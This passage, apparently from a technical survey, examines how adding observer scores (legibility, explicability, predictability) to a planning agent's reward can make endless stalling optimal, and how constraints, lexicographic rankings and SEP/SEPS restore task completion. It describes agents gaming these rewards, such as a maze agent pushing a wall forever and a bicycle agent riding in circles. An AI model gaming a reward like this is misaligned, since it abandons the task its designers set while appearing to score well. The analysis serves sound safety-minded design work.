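In the maze for action predictability, the agent had to cross an empty room where many routes were equally short, so the observer would often guess wrong. An agent that maximised action predictability alone did not cross the room, but took another path and then chose "down" forever. The observer could not see the agent and believed it was in a different cell, where "down" was the most likely action, so every guess was correct and every step scored 0.

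According to Proposition 1, the version in which the observer guesses actions is safe. But the proof assumes that she knows which state the agent is in, and therefore notices when it fails to leave. In this maze, she predicts the agent's actions while mistaken about where it is, so the proof does not apply.

Adding the task reward got the agent through the room. Lepers and colleagues explain that an infinite trajectory then has an infinite penalty, but this is true only without discounting. The stalled agent's position did not change, so it must have been pushing against a wall, which at $\gamma=0.99$ carries a total penalty of 100. Wandering forever without touching a wall would carry a penalty of only 1. The policy that finished scored −1.61 on the combined objective, so if the maze had let the agent walk forever without touching a wall and with every guess correct, the agent might well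 have chosen that over finishing.

Legibility needed the task reward for a different reason. Once the observer strongly believed in the right goal, the penalties became so small that the planning algorithm had difficulty converging on a policy that finishes. Even with the task reward, the agent returned to the same visible cell several times before heading for its goal. In a smaller maze, where the hidden stretch was short, it went straight to the goal. Likewise, action predictability needed no added cost in a smaller maze without the empty room.

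State predictability is the score with the known counterexample. Even so, like explicability, it produced a policy that finishes even when there is no task reward. The agent only took an occasional step back, because the observer thought it fairly likely that the agent had moved backwards while out of sight.

The table compares these agents with one that takes a shortest path and ignores the observer. All values are discounted totals from the starting cell, and the first two columns use the objective that each observer-aware agent maximised.

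| Objective | Objective value, observer-aware agent | Objective value, shortest path | Task return, observer-aware agent | Task return, shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility + task, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Legibility + task, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Explicability alone | −1.05 | −1.51 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Action predictability + task | −1.61 | −3.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
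| State predictability alone | −2.46 | −8.40 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

An agent that never finished would have a task return of −1 or worse, so these policies evidently finish. Each move lowers the return by 0.01, so the returns also give approximate path lengths (again a new calculation). Legibility lengthened the trip to the left goal from about 14 moves to 16, and the trip to the middle goal from about 12 to 20. State predictability added about four moves, and the other two objectives added almost none.

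### A checklist for designers

Four features of a problem make endless stalling more likely to be optimal.

- The best possible observer score per step is 0 or positive. A positive score is worse, because it pays the agent to prolong the task. Miura and Zilberstein describe an earlier measure of explicability as the probability that the agent is not random, and turn it into a penalty on the probability that it is. The two versions differ by exactly 1 per step. If the observer never suspects randomness, the penalty is 0 for any length of trip. Paid out at every step with $\gamma=0.99$, the original measure would be worth about 13 points to an agent that finishes in 14 moves and 100 to one that never does.

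- Time costs nothing. Miura and Zilberstein also discuss a self-driving car that wants to show a pedestrian that it has noticed her. The policy that maximises legibility alone brakes immediately and keeps braking until the car has stopped. Nothing in that reward pays the car to drive on afterwards.

- The designer discounts later rewards. A step cost then has to be large enough to outweigh the observer score that the agent loses by finishing, and the threshold rises with λ.

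- The observer cannot tell stalling from progress. She may be unable to see the agent, as in the maze with the empty room, or progress may be so rare that standing still is the best guess, as in the stay-or-try example. She may also expect the agent to stall. The person at the lift thinks that waiting is the sensible thing to do, so Proposition 1 gives that robot no protection: it applies only if the behaviour she expects would reach the goal.

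## Can a well-chosen weight guarantee completion?

A small enough λ often makes finishing optimal again, so a designer may prefer to keep the weighted sum and choose the weight carefully. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue against fixed weights for firm requirements, but they grant that a single objective works with any standard training method and adds little computation to each step. They also think a weight suits a preference with no clear threshold. That often describes an observer score, since few people could say exactly how legible a robot has to be, but it usually doesn't describe task completion.

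### The safe range

Suppose that the agent chooses from finitely many policies, as it does if it never randomises and there are finitely many states and actions. Pick a policy $c$ that completes the task and has a higher task return than every policy that fails. Only a failing policy $f$ with a better observer score can beat $c$, and the exchange-rate inequality gives a threshold for each of these. So $c$ beats every failing policy if

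$$\lambda \;<\; \min_{f\ \text{fails},\ E_f>E_c}\ \frac{J_c-J_f}{E_f-E_c}$$

Within this range the agent's best policy completes the task. It need not be $c$, because another completing policy may have a higher total. (This derivation is not from the literature, and neither are the numerical examples in this section that name no source.)

If the robot at the lift can only ride or wait, the limit is 1.78, as before. Suppose it can also hold the lift doors open until the person has seen that the lift works, and then ride, with a task return of 5 and an observer score of −2. Waiting has a task return of −2 and an observer score of −0.5, so holding the doors is 7 points better on the task and 1.5 units worse for the observer. Waiting scores higher overall only at weights above $7/1.5\approx 4.67$, so the safe range more than doubles. Trying other completing policies as $c$ can widen this range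 but never narrow it.

If several policies share the highest task return, a small enough λ also picks the one with the best observer score among them, without reducing task return. The gains can be large. In the seven mazes that Lepers and colleagues tested on people, consistent tie-breaking between shortest routes removed nearly half of the wrong guesses.

### What the designer has to know

The formula requires the task return and observer score of every failing policy with a higher observer score than $c$. A world with 50 states and four actions has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies, which is too many to list. A designer can use bounds instead. If no failing policy has a task return above $J_F$, and no policy, failing or not, has an observer score above $E_{\max}$, then any weight below $(J_c-J_F)/(E_{\max}-E_c)$ is safe.

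The maze with the empty room shows how loose the cautious limit can be. Lepers and colleagues added the task reward to the score for predictable actions, which amounts to λ = 1. Their policy that completed the task had a task return of −0.13 and, by subtraction, an observer score of −1.48. An agent that wanders forever without hitting a wall has a task return of −1, and its observer score cannot exceed 0. The limit is therefore $0.87/1.48\approx 0.59$, below the weight of 1 they used.

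The agent still finished. If the only way to fail were to push against a wall forever, weights in the tens would still be safe. To find the real limit, the designer would have to know whether the agent could wander the maze forever while the observer guesses every move correctly. Finding this out takes about as much work as solving the planning problem.

The formula also assumes that the agent does not randomise. Gong and Zhang's divergence score rewards randomising, and under that score the best mixture at the lift delivers the parcel with a probability below 1 at every positive weight. A designer who wants 90% of parcels delivered can set λ to about 1.19, and one who wants 99% can set it to about 0.88. At λ = 0.5 the robot leaves behind about one parcel in 100,000, which most people would accept, but only λ = 0 ensures that it leaves none behind.

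### When no positive weight is safe

An unbounded observer score can leave no range of weights that guarantees completion. Completing the task may score minus infinity, as when the observer is certain that the lift is broken, or never finishing may score plus infinity, as when each step adds a positive amount to the score without discounting.

The range of weights that guarantee completion is also empty if some failing policy earns at least as much task return as every completing policy and a better observer score. This can happen by accident, for example if the delivery earns 8 points and the trip uses 8 points' worth of electricity, so that a robot that stays put gets the same task return as one that delivers.

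More often, policies that nearly always succeed shrink the range of weights that guarantee completion. Suppose a robot gives up if the lift has not come within five minutes, which happens on 1% of trips, and that riding after that wait would surprise the person by 20 units instead of 4.5. The weighted objective then favours giving up on those trips once λ exceeds $8/20=0.4$. A designer who tests λ = 1 on a few dozen deliveries may never see the lift come late, and so may never see the robot give up.

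### Units and new environments

Dividing every task reward by ten leaves the task unchanged, because the same policies still have the highest return. But it also divides every gap $J_c-J_f$ by ten, so the safe range at the lift falls from 1.78 to 0.178. If an engineer rescales the rewards this way to make training more stable but keeps λ = 1, the robot will wait instead of delivering.

Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, say this difference in scales is why there is no bound on how much task performance the agent gives up. A common unit would make λ easier to interpret, but it would not supply the bound, because even if both terms were in euros, a gain in one could still offset a loss in the other. A common unit is also hard to find. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote an earlier paper on how difficult it is to put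 a meaningful price on scuffing a wall. Gong and Zhang's objective also needs a second weight for the terms that measure randomness, and Hanni and colleagues note in their later paper that the engineer has to tune both weights by trial and error.

Ramirez and colleagues describe the same problem in training neural networks. A coefficient has no meaning on its own, its effect is often nonlinear, and a value that works on one problem may fail on the next. In one example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding an acceptable coefficient took seven complete training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15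 might well have found a coefficient that gives 70%. But each attempt requires another training run, and the result holds only for that network and data.

For a goal-seeking agent, merely moving the goal can make a safe weight unsafe. Take an agent that earns 100 points on arrival, with $\gamma=0.99$ and no step cost. Its first move towards the goal surprises the observer by 5 units, and standing still surprises nobody. At λ = 1, setting off is worthwhile if

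$$100\times 0.99^{\,n} > 5$$

where $n$ is the number of steps to the goal. The agent sets off if the goal is 298 steps away, and stays where it is if the goal is 299 steps away. Engineers who tuned λ in a small test building would have had no sign of this.

### Compromises that no weight selects

There may be no weight that produces the behaviour a designer wants, even if the designer knows everything about the environment. Suppose a robot has three deterministic policies: go directly to the goal, take a detour that the observer finds easier to read, or stay at the start.

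| Policy | Task return $J$ | Observer score $E$ | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The detour beats the direct route only if λ is above 4/3, and beats staying only if λ is below 6/7, so no value of λ makes the robot choose the detour. As λ rises past 1, the robot switches from the direct route to staying, and its task return drops from full to zero, even though the detour is a good compromise.

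On a graph with $J$ on one axis and $E$ on the other, each weight sets the slope of a straight line, and the planner selects the last policy that line touches as it moves outwards. The detour lies just inside the line joining the other two policies, so no weight selects it. If the detour had an observer score of 5 instead of 3, it would lie outside that line, and every weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it.

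This is a well-known limitation of weighted sums. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate it by minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level between 0 and 1. The solution lies strictly between the two ends. Minimising $\cos x + c\sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which violates the constraint, and 0 for every $c$ above 1, which satisfies it but makes $\sin x$ much lower than necessary. More generally, they explain, a weighted sum reaches only those trade-offs that lie on the convex envelope of the curve of possible trade-offs. To check whether the desired trade-off lies there, the designer would need to know the curve around it, and would by then have solved the constrained problem.

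Randomising between going directly and staying put can produce intermediate average scores. A robot that goes directly 60% of the time and stays put 40% of the time has an average task return of 6 and an average observer score of 4, which are better than the detour's scores. But it fails to reach the goal on two trips in five, while a robot that takes the detour always reaches it.

Deterministic policies have other advantages. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, a robot justifies its route by comparing it with alternatives. The paper uses only deterministic alternatives because they are easier to describe and suit a task that the robot carries out once. Szepesvári (2020) adds in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that randomised decisions are hard to account for in applications such as autonomous driving. An agent meant to be understood has even more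 reason to avoid them.

### Multipliers and fixed weights

Optimisation theory has a standard way to turn a constraint into a weight. To maximise $E$ while keeping $J$ at or above a level $d$, one looks for the policy that maximises

$$E(\pi) + \mu\,\bigl(J(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

where $\mu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a price for falling short of $d$. Dividing by $\mu$ gives the usual weighted sum with $\lambda = 1/\mu$, apart from a constant. This suggests that the designer need only find the right multiplier and then maximise the sum as before.

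In the three-policy example, suppose that the average task return has to be at least 6 and the robot may randomise. The best choice is the 60–40 mixture, and the right multiplier is λ = 1. But at that weight, going directly, staying, and every mixture of the two all total 10, so a planner that maximises the sum may return any of them, including the policy that never leaves the start. The planner chooses going directly at λ = 0.99 and staying at λ = 1.01.

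Szepesvári calls the mistaken hope that the right multiplier will solve a constrained problem "the scalarization fallacy". An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, so a planner that maximises a weighted sum can always return one, but a constrained problem may have only randomised solutions. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, all her strategies have the same expected winnings, so knowing his strategy doesn't tell her how to play. She should still play each move a third of the time, because otherwise Bob could adapt and beat her.

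*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step does this perfectly. With fixed weights on the two regions, the agent either spends half its time in the middle or, if the larger weight exceeds 1, moves to that region and never leaves. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing the reward doesn't distinguish the optimal policy from any other.

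This happens even though the constrained problem and its weighted version have the same optimal value (there is no duality gap). The right weights give the best policy's value but don't identify the policy, unless only one policy maximises the weighted sum at those weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be common, because constrained problems often have randomised solutions.

Their remedy is to keep changing the weights while the agent runs. A region's weight rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. The agent learns beforehand what to do at every setting of the weights, and the current weights become part of the state it acts on. In effect, they record how far behind the agent is in each region. No single setting solves the problem, but the agent meets its targets on average by switching between settings. In a larger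 test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the state. It contrasts its bounded reward adjustment with an earlier design that drops the reward to minus infinity as soon as the agent breaks the constraint.

Long-run averages suit a patrol robot but are much less useful for a robot with a single parcel to deliver, because it has no later trips to make up for a failed delivery.

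### Could a cleverer reward do better?

A designer might look for a single reward, other than a weighted sum, that favours readable behaviour only among policies that do the task well. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis suggests that such a reward could exist, since it holds that maximising the expected total of one reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a limit on rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If one such reward ranks all policies in the same order as an objective built from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards gives that order too.

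One of the objectives they study ranks policies by one reward until that reward reaches a threshold, and by a second reward above it. A designer who requires task completion first and legibility second wants this kind of ranking. No single reward reproduces it, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

The theorem is about ranking all policies. Skalse and Abate point out that the problem is trivial if only the best policy matters, because any deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. The designer of the three-policy robot could reward it for each step along the detour, but would already have to know that the detour is the right answer, so the reward would add nothing. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

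Abel and colleagues ask instead whether a reward can mark out a set of acceptable policies. One of their examples has two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy picks the second action in both states. Any reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal. A reward can still rank all three above the unacceptable one if they don't have to be equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) later set out the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

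### The bicycle that rode in circles

Engineers had trouble with added rewards long before anyone used them to make robots readable. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) puts that goal 1,000 metres from the start. The agent was very unlikely to reach it by chance, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a bonus for riding towards it. At first they didn't penalise riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

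Suppose the bonus is one point for every 100 metres the bicycle moves closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 points. Riding in a circle 50 metres across brings the bicycle 50 metres closer and then takes it back, so each lap earns half a point, and 21 laps earn more than the direct ride. This bonus was at least meant to help with the task, which an observer score often is not. A legibility bonus that rewarded every rise in the observer's confidence, with no penalty for a fall, would similarly reward an agent for repeatedly confusing and then reassuring her.

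Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses of the wrong form, and identified a form that is always harmless. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Added up over a whole run, all the terms cancel except the first:

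$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If the task has terminal states, their potential must be 0. The total added reward depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which one is best. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle is still rewarded for moving toward the goal, but riding in circles no longer brings extra reward.

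With an observer score of this form, every weight would be safe, but the score would have no effect on the agent's best behaviour. Let the state include the observer's belief in the true goal, and let the potential equal that belief. Suppose that a gesture raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.9. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent immediately receives $0.99\times0.9-0.5=0.391$. It then loses 0.009 at every later step, because the potential is high and no longer rising. Those losses have a discounted total of 0.891, which brings the overall total to −0.5. If the agent instead leaves the belief at 0.5 forever, it loses 0.005 per step, and the discounted total is also −0.5.

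Such a bonus may help the agent learn faster, but it does not provide even the gains in legibility that a tiny λ would bring without hurting task performance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that potential-based bonuses preserve the whole set of optimal policies, so a legible shortest route and a confusing one remain tied. Breaking the tie requires a bonus of some other form, and Ng and colleagues proved that any such bonus can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

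## How does a constraint on the task restore the guarantee?

A weighted sum lets a better observer score make up for lost task return because both are terms in one total. The designer can instead take the task return out of the total and make it a condition that every candidate policy has to meet:

$$\max_{\pi}\ E(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge d$$

The agent now compares observer scores only among policies with a task return of at least $d$. At the lift, riding straight up has a task return of 6, holding the doors until the person sees that the lift works has 5, and waiting has −2. If the minimum is 4 and the robot does not randomise, waiting is no longer a candidate. The robot holds the doors, because that has a better observer score than riding (−2 against −5). It would still deliver the parcel if the observer score for waiting were a million. (This example is a new calculation,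 as are the others in this section that name no source.)

The units of the observer score also no longer matter. Switching to base-2 logarithms lowered the threshold weight at the lift, but it does not change which admissible policy has the best score. The designer still has to choose $d$, but $d$ is at least in units of task reward.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to an MDP one or more cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_k$, which assign a cost to each step in the way that $R$ assigns a reward, and a limit $d_i$ for each. The agent maximises its return over the policies that satisfy

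$$J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\qquad\text{for every } i$$

Engineers often use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) to maximise task reward while limiting a safety cost. Research on readable agents instead puts the task reward in the constraint. Miura and Zilberstein, for example, make legibility the primary objective and use the constraint to protect the task reward, which is the secondary objective.

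A common way to solve a CMDP is linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear conditions. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. They have to balance, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. If $\rho(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, then

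$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a)$$

Every return is a sum of these visit counts multiplied by rewards, so the objective and the constraints are linear. Solving the program gives the best counts, and the agent then chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

### Admitting only plans that reach the goal

Classical planning has the simplest constraint, because a sequence of actions that misses the goal does not count as a plan. Kulkarni and colleagues add a limit on cost when they search for explicable plans. If $\Pi_G$ is the set of plans that reach the goal, their search looks for the most explicable plan in

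$$\{\pi\in\Pi_G : \text{cost}(\pi)\le c_{\max}\}$$

The algorithm builds plans one action at a time. It always continues with the partial plan that looks most explicable so far and discards any extension that would exceed $c_{\max}$. When a plan reaches the goal, the algorithm records it and keeps looking for a better one.

The search cannot stop at the first plan it finds, because explicability can rise or fall as a plan grows. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Only the last action would confuse other drivers. Their definition of an explicable plan adds cost and distance, but the search uses cost only as an upper limit. Every plan the search returns reaches the goal at a cost the designer accepted in advance.

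Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, do the same for legibility. They define the most legible plan for a goal $g$ as

$$\pi_{\text{legible}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_g}\ \text{legibility}(\pi,g)$$

where $\Pi_g$ contains only plans that reach $g$. In their example, a scout robot searches a dangerous building while a commander follows it on a map without obstacles. The legible route crosses some obstacles and costs more than the optimal one, but it stays away from the other rooms and ends in the right one.

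To find such plans, an existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method then selects the one with the highest legibility minus a small multiple of its length. This score is also a weighted sum, but it ranks only plans that reach the goal, so a poor weight can make the plan long without making it fail. The length penalty was necessary because in some test problems the agent could keep raising its legibility by repeating a loop of actions. Without the penalty, its plans could be three to six times as long as the optimal ones.

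In both papers, actions have deterministic outcomes. If actions can fail, the natural equivalent of $\Pi_G$ is the set of proper policies, with the goal as the terminal state, and this set may be empty.

### Putting completion first

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) covers tasks where every policy may fail, such as climbing Mount Everest. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. If failure has infinite cost, every policy for such a task has infinite expected cost, so comparing expected costs cannot identify the best one.

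They therefore rank policies by two numbers in a fixed order. Let $P^\pi$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches the goal, and $K^\pi$ its average cost over the runs that do. Policy $\pi'$ is better than $\pi$ if

$$P^{\pi'}>P^{\pi},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P^{\pi'}=P^{\pi}\ \text{ and }\ K^{\pi'}<K^{\pi}$$

Freire and Delgado describe this kind of rule as a lexicographic preference, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Kolobov and colleagues consider only cost, but a designer who wanted a readable agent could replace $K^\pi$ with the observer score. No improvement in that score could then make up for even a tiny fall in the probability of completion.

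Other versions differ in whether they count the cost of failed runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* also counts only the cost of paths that reach the goal, while *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* includes failed runs. If an observer score replaced cost, the first approach would ignore how confusing a robot is on runs that fail.

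Kolobov and colleagues solve their problem in two stages. They first ignore cost and compute $P^*(s)$, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each state. They then remove the dead ends and keep only the actions that preserve this probability, meaning those with

$$\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')=P^*(s)$$

For these actions, the method multiplies each transition probability by $P^*(s')/P^*(s)$, which gives the probability of the transition in runs that eventually succeed. The result is a valid stochastic shortest path problem, so standard methods can find the lowest-cost policy.

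With some observer scores, this procedure still doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. In the stay-or-try example, trying reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and the observer guesses the next state. An agent that keeps trying will succeed eventually, so $P^*=1$ at the start. Staying leaves the agent in the same state, where $P^*$ is still 1, so the filter keeps staying as an allowed action. In the second stage, staying forever scores 0 and trying scores −1, so the agent stays forever.

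Staying forever is the worst policy under the ranking, because its probability of completion is 0. The two-stage method does not rule it out, because the method checks one action at a time and relies on endless delay having an infinite cost. Kolobov and colleagues explicitly assume such a cost. Adding a small cost per step to the observer score would make the cost of endless delay infinite again, as long as the designer does not discount future costs.

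Kolobov and colleagues also study a finite penalty $D$ for failing, which has the same problems as a weight. In one example, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and a safe action costs 3 and always reaches it. At $D=4$ both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may choose either. They prove that above some threshold for $D$ the best policies are the same as under the strict ranking. They know of no principled way to find a suitable value in advance, but they say one is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem.

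A strict ranking can also be too cautious. An agent would accept any amount of confusion to raise its probability of success from 99.98% to 99.99%. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, instead lets the designer choose an acceptable failure probability $\varepsilon$ and minimises cost over the policies that satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never reaches the goal})\le\varepsilon$$

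Freire, Delgado, Crispino and colleagues had already relaxed the strict requirement in other ways. To make his version easier to solve, Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted sum that adds $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ for each step $t$ at which the agent has not yet reached the goal. The sum is 1 for a run that never reaches the goal and $1-\gamma^n$ for a run that reaches it after $n$ steps.

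The sum is never lower than the true failure probability, so a policy that keeps the sum within the limit also keeps the failure probability within it. But the sum counts a late arrival as a partial failure. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that always arrives after 14 steps has a sum of 0.13 and would break a 5% limit. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lowers the sum to 0.014, and the policy passes.

### A minimum return from every state

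Hanni and colleagues limit the loss of return in *Safe Explicable Planning* (SEP). Let $V_R^\pi(s)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the agent's true model, and $V_R^*(s)$ the highest return possible from there. A policy is admissible if

$$V_R^\pi(s)\ \ge\ \delta\,V_R^*(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. Among these policies, the agent maximises its return in the observer's MDP, which may also have a different discount factor. Hanni and colleagues assume that the better a policy does in her model, the more she expects it. They consider only policies that do not randomise.

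Applying the bound to every state matters when trouble is rare. The robot that gives up if the lift has not come within five minutes does so on 1% of trips. If failing to deliver reduces its return by 8 points, giving up on those trips lowers its average return from the start by only 0.08. SEP also applies the bound to the state where the robot has already waited five minutes. Giving up there loses nearly all the return still available, so a high $\delta$ rules it out.

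Hanni and colleagues suggest choosing $\delta$ by looking at the returns of acceptable behaviour. In one of their simulations, an agent walks along a cliff to a goal. The best route earns 94 points, the longest safe detour earns 90, and falling off the cliff earns far less, so they suggest a bound of $90/94\approx0.957$. The bound works only where the best return is positive. If the best return were −10, 90% of it would be −9, which no policy could achieve.

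SEP cannot use the standard linear program, because the objective and the constraint assume different dynamics. The same policy has one set of visit counts in the real environment, $x_R$, and another in the environment that the observer imagines, $x_H$. The constraint is linear in $x_R$ and the objective is linear in $x_H$. But both sets have to describe the same policy, so they must agree on how often the agent chooses each action:

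$$\frac{x_R(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_R(s,a')}=\frac{x_H(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x_H(s,a')}$$

Multiplying this out gives products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. (Hanni and colleagues mention the mismatch between the two sets of counts but do not give this equation.)

They search through policies instead. First they remove every action $a$ for which

$$Q_R^*(s,a)<\delta\,V_R^*(s)$$

Here $Q_R^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. If that return is too low to meet the bound, every policy that uses $a$ in state $s$ violates the bound. The remaining actions can still violate it in combination, so the search has to evaluate whole policies.

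The search starts from the policy with the highest task return and changes one action at a time, always to an action that is no better for the task, so task return never rises along a branch. Once a policy breaks the bound in any state, all policies further down that branch break it too, and the search can skip them. In a small cliff world with about 4.3 billion policies and $\delta=0.95$, removing actions left about 262,000 policies, and the search evaluated only 2,816 of them.

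The search usually finds several solutions, because one policy may do better than another in the observer's model from some states and worse from others. It returns the Pareto set, which contains every admissible policy that no other admissible policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well from every state and better from at least one.

Hanni and colleagues also offer a faster, greedy search that returns a single policy. It again starts from the policy with the highest task return, but changes actions to improve the return in the observer's model, and accepts a change only if the bound still holds. They claim the result always belongs to the Pareto set, but there is a simple counterexample.

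Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and its usual choice earns 5 task points at each. An alternative at the first junction earns 4 task points and adds 1 point in the observer's model, while an alternative at the second earns 4.3 task points and adds 3 points in the observer's model. With $\delta=0.85$ and no discounting, the robot must earn at least 8.5 task points in total, including at least 4.25 at the second junction, so it can take either alternative but not both.

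If the greedy search starts with the first junction, it accepts the change there and then has to reject the better change at the second. It then stops, because undoing the first change alone would lower the return in the observer's model. Making only the second change would have been better from both junctions. The greedy search still respects the task bound, but it may miss a more explicable policy.

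### A minimum average return, with safety limits

In *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (SEPS), Hanni and colleagues keep the observer's score and the task return in the same environment. They replace the observer's MDP with a reward $u_H$ that a program can learn from people's comparisons of behaviour, and evaluate it under the true dynamics $T_A$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J_{u_H,T_A}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{R_A,T_A}(\pi)\ge d_0,\qquad J_{C_i,T_A}(\pi)\le d_i$$

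where $R_A$ is the agent's task reward and the $C_i$ are safety costs. With only one set of dynamics, this is an ordinary CMDP. They also drop the terms that reward randomness in Gong and Zhang's objective, so the designer no longer has to weight them. As a result, the agent concentrates on the most expected behaviour it can produce and does not try to match the whole range of the observer's expectations.

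The minimum task return and the safety limits prevent different problems. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car merges into motorway traffic. Its passenger expects it to merge as fast as possible, but its task is to save energy by avoiding hard acceleration and braking. A minimum distance from other cars would make fast merging safer, but the car might still speed up and brake hard to get into a small gap. The minimum task return limits how much energy it can waste this way.

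The guarantee in SEPS is weaker than in SEP because $J_{R_A,T_A}$ is an average over the agent's starting states. But SEPS can handle continuous movements and environments that the agent has to learn about by trial and error.

Hanni and colleagues solve the problem by adapting Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. At each step, the algorithm approximates the returns by straight lines and looks for the best change in the parameters, $x$:

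$$\begin{aligned}
\max_x\ \ & g^{\mathsf T}x\\
\text{subject to}\ \ & c_0-b_0^{\mathsf T}x\le0\\
& c_1+b_1^{\mathsf T}x\le0\\
& \tfrac12x^{\mathsf T}Hx\le\kappa
\end{aligned}$$

The vectors $g$, $b_0$ and $b_1$ show how a small change in the parameters affects the observer score, the task return and the safety cost. The task return falls short of its required minimum by $c_0=d_0-J_{R_A,T_A}$, which is negative when the return exceeds that minimum. The safety cost exceeds its limit by $c_1$. The last condition keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's, because the linear approximations hold only for small changes.

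If the current policy meets all the constraints, the best change has the form

$$x=\frac1\mu\,H^{-1}\left(g+\nu_0b_0-\nu_1b_1\right)$$

The numbers $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ act as weights on the task return and the safety cost, and $\mu$ sets the step size. Unlike a fixed λ, these weights are recalculated at every step as the agent learns. The weight $\nu_0$ is 0 whenever the task return is far enough above its minimum that a small step cannot break the constraint.

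Errors in the approximation can still produce a policy that breaks a constraint. The algorithm then stops improving the observer score and moves the parameters in the direction that best reduces the violation. If the policy breaks several constraints, the algorithm either combines the corrections or makes them one at a time. Once the policy satisfies every constraint again, the algorithm goes back to improving the observer score.

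### A limit on the loss at each step

Miura and Zilberstein considered using a CMDP for legible behaviour but found it impractical. The legibility reward depends on what the observer believes, so each state has to include that belief as well as the agent's situation. Different histories lead to different beliefs, and a linear program would need separate variables for every combination of situation and belief that can occur.

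They therefore limit the loss from each individual action. If $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the same task values as in SEP (without the subscript $R$), a legible policy may choose $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\le\ell$$

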